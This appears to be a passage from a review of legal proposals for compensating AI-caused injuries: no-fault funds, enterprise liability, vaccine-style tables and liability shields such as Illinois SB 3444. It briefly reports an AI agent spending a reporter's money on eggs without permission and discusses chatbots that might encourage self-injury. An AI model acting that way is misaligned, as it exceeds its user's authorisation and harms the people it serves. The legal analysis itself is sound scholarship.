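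A victim would file a claim with the car owner's insurer, which would pass the paperwork to the fund for a commission. An administrative judge would settle disputes, as in workers' compensation. This arrangement assumes that most cars have private owners and most passengers are the owners' relatives. *Commuting to Mars*, a published response, calls the scheme sensible for the way people use cars today but warns that it could fail if that changes. A passenger in a driverless taxi, for example, has no existing relationship with the owner's insurer. She could also still sue the taxi company for negligent maintenance under the scheme, so some disputes about fault would return.

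### Logue's wider scheme

In a 2019 article for the Cato Institute, Logue had already proposed a broader rule for cars, under which carmakers would pay for crashes involving any new car, including those with human drivers. This would avoid the wait for a 25 percent threshold and many of the disputes that arise when a driverless car hits an ordinary one. It would also reward safer technology directly, because if driverless cars crashed less, their price would include a smaller charge for accidents. But new cars in general would become more expensive, and Logue recognised that poorer families might not be able to afford them. He also left open how to treat cars already on the road.

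His 2026 article sets three conditions for making any business pay for injuries without proof of fault. The business must be the party that can reduce the risk at the lowest cost, and having to pay must lead it to do so. Consumers must lack the incentive to avoid the risk themselves, because they misjudge it and because their own insurance hides its cost. The injuries that still occur must happen separately rather than to many people at once, so that the business can insure against them and include the cost in its price.

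Logue thinks that physical injuries from AI meet these conditions. He sketches a federal law under which companies that make or deploy AI systems would pay for all such injuries. It would pay scheduled benefits for both financial and other losses, whereas his 2019 plan would probably have paid only for financial ones. Administrative judges would decide claims, and victims could no longer sue under state law for injuries the law covered. He adds that courts could move in the same direction without a new law. But a court can hardly draw up a table of fixed payments, so victims would get only the part of the exchange that removes the requirement of fault, though that may be the better part for them.

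Financial advice fails the third condition. Suppose one in 10,000 robotaxi passengers is injured each year. A company with a million passengers can expect about 100 injuries and add their cost to its fares. But if share prices fall by 30 percent, nearly all of an AI adviser's clients lose money at once, leaving hardly anyone to spread the loss over. Logue would hold such advisers to strict duties of care and loyalty and make them pay for failures in carrying out a transaction, but would not make them guarantee the result.

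He also excludes legal AI. A good reason to do so is that most lawsuits have a loser, however good the advice was, so without a test of fault the adviser would be insuring outcomes it could not control. The point about markets does not fit legal AI very well, because one client losing a lawsuit seldom makes the others lose theirs.

A single error can also injure many people. A bad software update could reach every car of one make overnight, and a medical system that misreads a certain kind of scan may do so in every hospital that uses it. Logue's third condition therefore probably holds for everyday accidents but is doubtful for the worst ones. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are optimistic about insurance in general. They say that existing policies already cover some AI liability without mentioning it, and they expect special AI policies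 to grow as cyber insurance did when it went from almost nothing to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They too want to treat bodily injury separately from other kinds of AI loss. The growth of cyber insurance is encouraging, but it does not show how insurers would price one error that injures thousands of people.

### Paying for the same injury twice

A different objection applies even if insurers are willing to sell the cover. Many victims already have their own insurance, and Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that enterprise liability would duplicate it and make compensation more expensive.

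If a delivery robot knocked down a pedestrian and she needed $40,000 of hospital treatment, her health insurance would normally cover the bill. If the robot company were liable, its own insurance would have to cover the same bill, and its customers would pay for that through the price of deliveries. Geistfeld accepts that liability without proof of fault might make robots safer, because negligence can be hard to prove. But if it prevented $20 million of injuries a year and added $30 million to the cost of insurance, the public, including the people the rule was supposed to help, would be $10 million worse off.

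Logue sees the same health policy as part of the problem. Health and disability insurers do not adjust their premiums for the AI products their customers use. Someone who takes a badly designed robotaxi every day pays no more for health insurance than someone who walks, so the passenger has no financial reason to choose a safer taxi. The taxi company does not pay the hospital bill either. Logue made the same argument about ordinary driving in 2019, noting that some car insurers could track how sharply their customers braked while health insurers ignored driving altogether.

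Both arguments can be right, since Geistfeld is mainly concerned with the cost of getting money to victims and Logue with preventing injuries. Logue conceded part of Geistfeld's case in his article for the Cato Institute, writing that ordinary health insurers almost certainly provide medical cover more cheaply than car insurers do. Theory alone is not enough to determine whether the gain in safety would exceed the extra cost of insurance.

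The objection that an injury fund would duplicate existing insurance is much stronger for hospital bills than for lost wages. Abraham and Rabin note that few people have private disability insurance that would cover a large loss of earnings, so the fund would often provide wage cover that people lack. For medical bills, they want the fund to pay first and to reimburse any health insurer that has already paid. This should stop victims from collecting twice and lower health premiums somewhat, but two organisations would still have to handle the same bill. It would be simpler for the fund to pay only what other insurance did not. Abraham and Rabin reject this because carmakers would then avoid much of the cost of their accidents and have much less reason to prevent them.

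### Employers and AI companies

In workers' compensation, the injured worker's employer pays, and it is usually clear who that is. The insurer knows how many people the employer has, what they earn and roughly how dangerous their trade is. Driverless cars are a close match because their makers are easy to identify and an insurer can count cars or miles instead of wages. A carmaker buys parts and software from many suppliers, but Abraham and Rabin expect it to recover costs from them through its contracts. David Vladeck, a law professor whose 2014 proposal they discuss, would instead make the carmaker and its suppliers jointly liable. Abraham and Rabin think he worries too much about working out which of these companies caused a crash.

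The comparison with an employer is weaker for many other AI products. One company may train the model behind a hospital's diagnostic system, a second may adapt it for reading scans, and the hospital decides how its doctors use it. The doctor cannot change the model, and the company that trained it may never see how the hospital works. Logue would charge both makers and users of AI systems. In his 2019 article, he suggests that contracts could divide the cost, provided they did not leave it with a company that could not pay. That seems workable between a large developer and a large hospital, but a small clinic might have to accept whatever terms the developer offered.

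Other scholars would keep ordinary tort law for most of these cases. Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence for foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which many AI products run. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, opposes strict liability for all AI harms, partly because an AI treadmill and an AI demolition robot pose very different risks. He also sees no good theory for giving AI injuries a separate tort system. If a driverless car and a human driver each broke a pedestrian's leg, it would be odd for only the human driver's victim to have to prove negligence. Logue can answer this objection because his conditions apply to any product or service that causes physical harm. But that makes his proposal a much larger change in tort law than one limited to AI, and harder to pass.

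Unlike employees, many victims would also have had no agreement with the company that pays them. Workers had little say in the original bargain, but they worked for the company that would pay them, and some could negotiate their wages. A pedestrian has no dealings with the company whose car hits her. Abraham and Rabin consider the objection that people in ordinary cars never chose to buy or ride in a driverless one and might reasonably want to keep their right to sue. They reply that payment for every injury, even without negligence or a defect, is a generous exchange for that right. They also expect the right to lose value as driverless cars improve, because fewer crashes will give victims grounds to sue.

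This is a good answer for most people. A pedestrian with a broken leg would rather have her bills and wages paid promptly than spend years trying to prove a software defect. The answer is less convincing for someone with a strong case and losses above the ceiling. Abraham and Rabin suggest that people without a driverless car could buy extra cover from the fund, but few pedestrians would think to insure themselves against other people's cars.

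The maker of a driverless car controls how it drives and can correct a mistake in every car with one update, whereas the mine owners could not cheaply control how their miners worked. If charging companies for injuries makes any product safer, it should make driverless cars safer.

Someone would still have to decide which injuries the car had caused. Ellen Bublick, who reviewed a draft of the scheme for Jotwell in 2018, pointed out that snow, road design and signals from other vehicles would continue to contribute to crashes after human drivers were gone. An "arising out of" test can deal with many of these cases by making the carmaker pay whenever its car was in the crash. The test helps much less when an AI system recommends the wrong treatment for a patient who is already ill, because it may be impossible to tell how much of her later suffering came from the advice and how much from the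 disease.

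## Proposals for compensation funds where fault or cause is hard to trace

It can be hard to tell whether a vaccine caused an injury, just as it can be hard to tell whether bad medical advice from an AI system did. For example, a child who has a seizure a week after a vaccination might have had it anyway. Several authors who want to compensate people harmed by AI therefore start from the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 1986, rather than from workers' compensation.

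### How the vaccine programme works

Congress created the vaccine injury compensation programme mainly to keep manufacturers in business. After a wave of lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, only one American company still made it in 1984, according to Tran's *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025). Under the programme, people must claim from a federal trust fund before they can sue. The fund gets its money from a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease it protects against, so a measles, mumps and rubella shot brings in $2.25.

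A person claiming a vaccine injury files a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims against the federal health department rather than the manufacturer. A judicial officer called a special master decides the claim, using an official table that lists injuries for each vaccine and the time within which they must begin. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus shot, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Someone whose injury is not in the table, or began outside the time limit, has to prove causation with medical evidence. The fund pays medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and it usually pays the claimant's lawyer. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) cites a study that found the fund had paid more than $4 billion by 2019.

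The law gives special masters 240 days to decide a petition. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, found in 2015 that cases often took years and that the two sides fought over them much as they would in court. Many disputes were about causation, since most claims by then fell outside the table. She offered this as a warning to reformers who hoped to move other injury claims to special tribunals. The government could shorten the disputes by adding injuries to the table, but the fund would then pay more people whom the vaccine had not harmed.

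Unlike most workers' compensation claims, a vaccine claim depends on a medical question, which the table settles in advance for whole groups of people. The programme also has no experience rating, so a vaccine maker pays the same tax per dose however many people its product injures. Claimants keep more of their right to sue than workers do. After going through the programme, they can reject its award and sue the manufacturer, although the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they cannot argue the vaccine's design was defective.

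### Who would pay, and for what

Sie (2025), in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, argues for a similar programme for patients injured by medical AI. He starts from the theory that tort law exists so that the victim of a wrong can hold the wrongdoer to account. On this view, a patient who cannot show that anyone breached a duty to her has no tort claim, however badly hurt she is. Judges should not stretch the law to give her one, and a programme should compensate her instead. By the same reasoning, a patient who can prove negligence does have a claim, and a fund that took it away would fit the theory badly. If lawmakers copied the vaccine programme closely, a small tax on each AI-read scan would finance the fund, and patients would have to apply to it before suing.

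In *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, Tran (2025) proposes a public fund for people harmed in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which a regulator relaxes some of its rules for companies testing new technology. Proving that a company was negligent is hard if it followed the relaxed rules. In the European Union's sandboxes, the company remains liable for damage to others, while Utah's law exempts the state from any liability. Tran thinks the state should pay victims because it shares responsibility for harm caused by a trial it designs and supervises. Victims would have to show that the AI system caused the harm, but not that anyone was at fault or that the system was defective. The fund would operate alongside companies' strict liability, though Tran leaves open whether it should supplement lawsuits or replace them.

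Public money is easier to justify here than elsewhere because the trial would not exist without the state. The need for the scheme is less clear, since Tran concedes that existing liability rules have not demonstrably held back innovation or produced pressing cases. The scheme would therefore be a precaution.

Courts generally hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen. In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) argue that some machine-learning systems fail in ways nobody could have foreseen. They propose "AI guarantee schemes", modelled on the funds that repay depositors when a bank fails. These would cover losses for which no court could hold anyone liable because the harm was unforeseeable, and losses too complicated or expensive to sue over. AI companies in each sector would probably have to join. They would pay in advance, and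 riskier companies would pay more. Victims could still sue unless they accepted the fund's payment.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi would also make negligence harder to prove. Under a formula that some American courts use, a company is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could expect to prevent. That expected harm is the probability of an injury, P, times the size of the loss, L. They would add the social benefit of AI, U, to the cost of the precaution, B, so that a company would be negligent only if

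P × L > B + U

Suppose an $8,000 test would have prevented a 1 percent chance of a $1 million injury. The expected harm is $10,000, so skipping the test is negligent under the usual formula. If a court also counted a $5,000 social benefit in the defendant's favor, skipping the test would not be negligent. More victims would then depend on the fund. Erdélyi and Erdélyi do not recommend how much of a loss it should cover.

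Haykel, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, focuses on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In one of his examples, an OpenAI agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. Haykel suggests starting with pilot funds for narrow uses, such as covering unauthorised payments above a minimum amount. The industry would finance the funds, and a schedule would set the amount of compensation.

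He also describes two ways of combining a fund with lawsuits. Under some no-fault car insurance laws, people with severe injuries can still sue. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the responsible company cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from it. For AI agents, the oil-spill arrangement looks better, because victims get their money quickly and the company still has a reason to be careful. But the fund, instead of the victim, then has to prove the case against the company.

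In *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, Henson (2025) proposes a framework for AI, in areas such as health care and driverless cars, similar to the one for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to buy private insurance, and the federal government guaranteed payment for losses above that insurance's limit of roughly $50 million to $65 million. Victims in the nuclear system still claim against the operator, and the government's guarantee ensures there is money to pay them.

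*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers the international version of this arrangement for AI harm that crosses borders, but doesn't propose a particular institution. The Paris Convention on nuclear accidents requires at least €700 million of private cover, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together. Victims bring all claims against the reactor's operator, whether or not it was at fault.

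Choosing that one company is much harder for AI. In one of Tran's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open model, and the chatbot gives out false health information. If every claim went to the local company, victims would know whom to pursue, but a start-up could not pay as a nuclear operator can. Sending the claims to the American developer instead would make it pay for a product it might never have seen.

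### A missed tumour and a chatbot

A no-fault fund still has to determine whether the product caused the harm. Haykel writes that such a fund need only verify that harm occurred and falls within a covered category. That is enough for the egg order, because the grocery account shows it, but not for a patient who was already ill, since the illness may have caused the harm.

Suppose an AI system misses a small lung tumour on a scan, and a doctor finds it nine months later. With prompt treatment, 60 of 100 such patients would have survived for five years, but after the delay only 40 do. Of the 60 who die, 40 would have died anyway, and no test can identify the 20 whom the delay killed. Under the more-likely-than-not rule that defeats many occupational disease claims, a compensation fund would pay none of the 60 families. If it presumed causation, it would pay all 60, three times the number the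 delay killed. Paying each family a third of the full award is probably the best rule, because the total would match the harm done and every family would receive something, although 20 would get far less than they had lost.

To apply any of these rules sensibly, the fund would need the original scan, the system's output and a record of what the doctor did with it. It would also need the stage of the tumour at both dates, survival rates for each stage, and some way of knowing whether the patient had missed appointments. It would then have to decide what a correct reading would have been. Unlike a vaccine, which causes injury by being given, a diagnostic system often causes injury by missing something, so the fund has to compare its reading with a better one. If most radiologists would have missed the tumour too, it is not obvious that the AI caused any harm, but asking what a competent reader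 would have seen comes close to asking about fault.

*Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, an economic analysis, shows that a payment giving the developer a reason to improve the software also insures the patient against her own neglect if these records cannot separate the software's errors from her failure to follow treatment and the natural course of the disease. Developers may also design the records with future liability in mind. A fund would therefore do well to set its own record-keeping rules before accepting claims.

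If a man injures himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot about his despair, the records may be much better, since the company may have every word. The fund would need those conversations, his medical history and some account of what else was happening in his life. It would check whether he had thought of harming himself before, and whether the chatbot encouraged him, missed the warning signs or urged him to get help. Even then, it could not be sure what he would have done without the chatbot. Logue's limit to physical harm does not avoid this problem, because the man's injury is physical.

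Under a table like the one for vaccines, a fund could presume that a chatbot caused any self-injury within a week of a long conversation. Suppose that 200 of every million heavy users injure themselves this way in a year, compared with 180 of every million similar people who do not use chatbots. The fund would pay for all 200 injuries, although chatbots would have caused only about 20. Even that estimate would be uncertain, because people in distress may be more likely to use chatbots heavily, and chatbots may have talked some users out of hurting themselves. A narrower table could cover only cases in which the chatbot had encouraged the injury. This would exclude many doubtful claims, but the fund would again have to judge how the product had behaved.

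### Prices, incentives and disasters

An insurer can price a roofing firm's cover from decades of roofers' claims, but AI agents have no such history. Haykel warns that a fund might therefore charge companies too little to pay victims, or so much that it held back useful products. He proposes a federal system for reporting incidents, together with the pilots, which would produce their own claims data. This should work for unauthorised payments, but it is less promising for diagnostic systems and chatbots, because a report of an injury does not establish its cause, and last year's injuries may be a poor guide to a new model's risks.

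Haykel also worries that companies will take less care if a common pool pays for their mistakes. Erdélyi and Erdélyi would charge riskier companies more, but a fund can do that accurately only once it has the missing data. Tran answers that a state can pay victims and use other means to keep companies careful. That is true in principle, but in sandboxes regulators often suspend the fines that would normally do this. Most of the pressure would then have to come from the companies' own liability, which Tran wants the public fund to reduce.

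If companies can choose whether to join a fund, the safest have the most reason to stay out. Suppose five companies each cause $1 million of injuries a year and five others each cause $5 million. An equal charge would be $3 million a year for each company. The five safer companies would leave, and the charge for the rest would rise to $5 million. Compulsory membership, which Erdélyi and Erdélyi favour, solves this for companies that a government can compel to pay. A government would have difficulty collecting from a foreign developer that gives its model away.

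Very large losses are a harder problem. Erdélyi and Erdélyi thought a shock was unlikely to empty the fund, and saw little need for a power to collect more money afterwards. But as Tran points out, an error in a widely used model can spread to many of the products built on it. Thousands of claims could then arrive together. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, writes that many experts expect AI to create risks that no insurer can cover, including human extinction. Few if any companies could be held to account after such a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them little reason to take care. Trout proposes making the state the insurer of last resort.

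Tran objects that public guarantees could leave taxpayers bearing the losses while companies keep the profits. Charging companies for the guarantee in advance would meet much of this objection. Someone would still have to set the price without any record of similar disasters, and no government could compensate people for the worst of them.

### Protection from suits without a fund

Some bills would protect AI companies from lawsuits and pay victims nothing in return. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that OpenAI supported Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which covers developers of the most expensive AI models. The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), defines a "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must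 have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways. Either someone made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model did something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

The bill would shield a developer from liability for such a disaster if the developer did not cause it intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model. A developer that was merely negligent could therefore escape liability. The bill creates no fund, table of benefits or duty to insure. Its threshold is also odd, because victims could still sue for negligence if a model's autonomous crime seriously injured 99 people and did little property damage, but could all lose that right if it seriously injured 100.

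The bill had not passed by June 2026. The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's record, *SB3444* (2026). Illinois enacted a different AI law that summer, which requires large developers to have plans for reducing risk and to undergo yearly independent audits, as ABC7 Chicago reported in *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Victims cannot sue under this law, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, but that does not take away the ordinary injury suits they already have.

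Haykel discusses two earlier proposals to shield AI developers from liability. California's SB 813 would protect developers that passed private audits, and the federal RISE Act would protect those that disclosed enough about AI tools used by licensed professionals such as doctors. He doubts that auditing and disclosure standards are mature enough to justify full immunity. As an alternative, he suggests protecting developers only from claims by their customers, who chose the product, and letting bystanders sue. He also suggests giving immunity only to companies that accept outside audits and pay into a no-fault fund. SB 3444 has a version of the safety conditions but not the fund, so developers would get the protection that employers won in workers' compensation without paying the injured.
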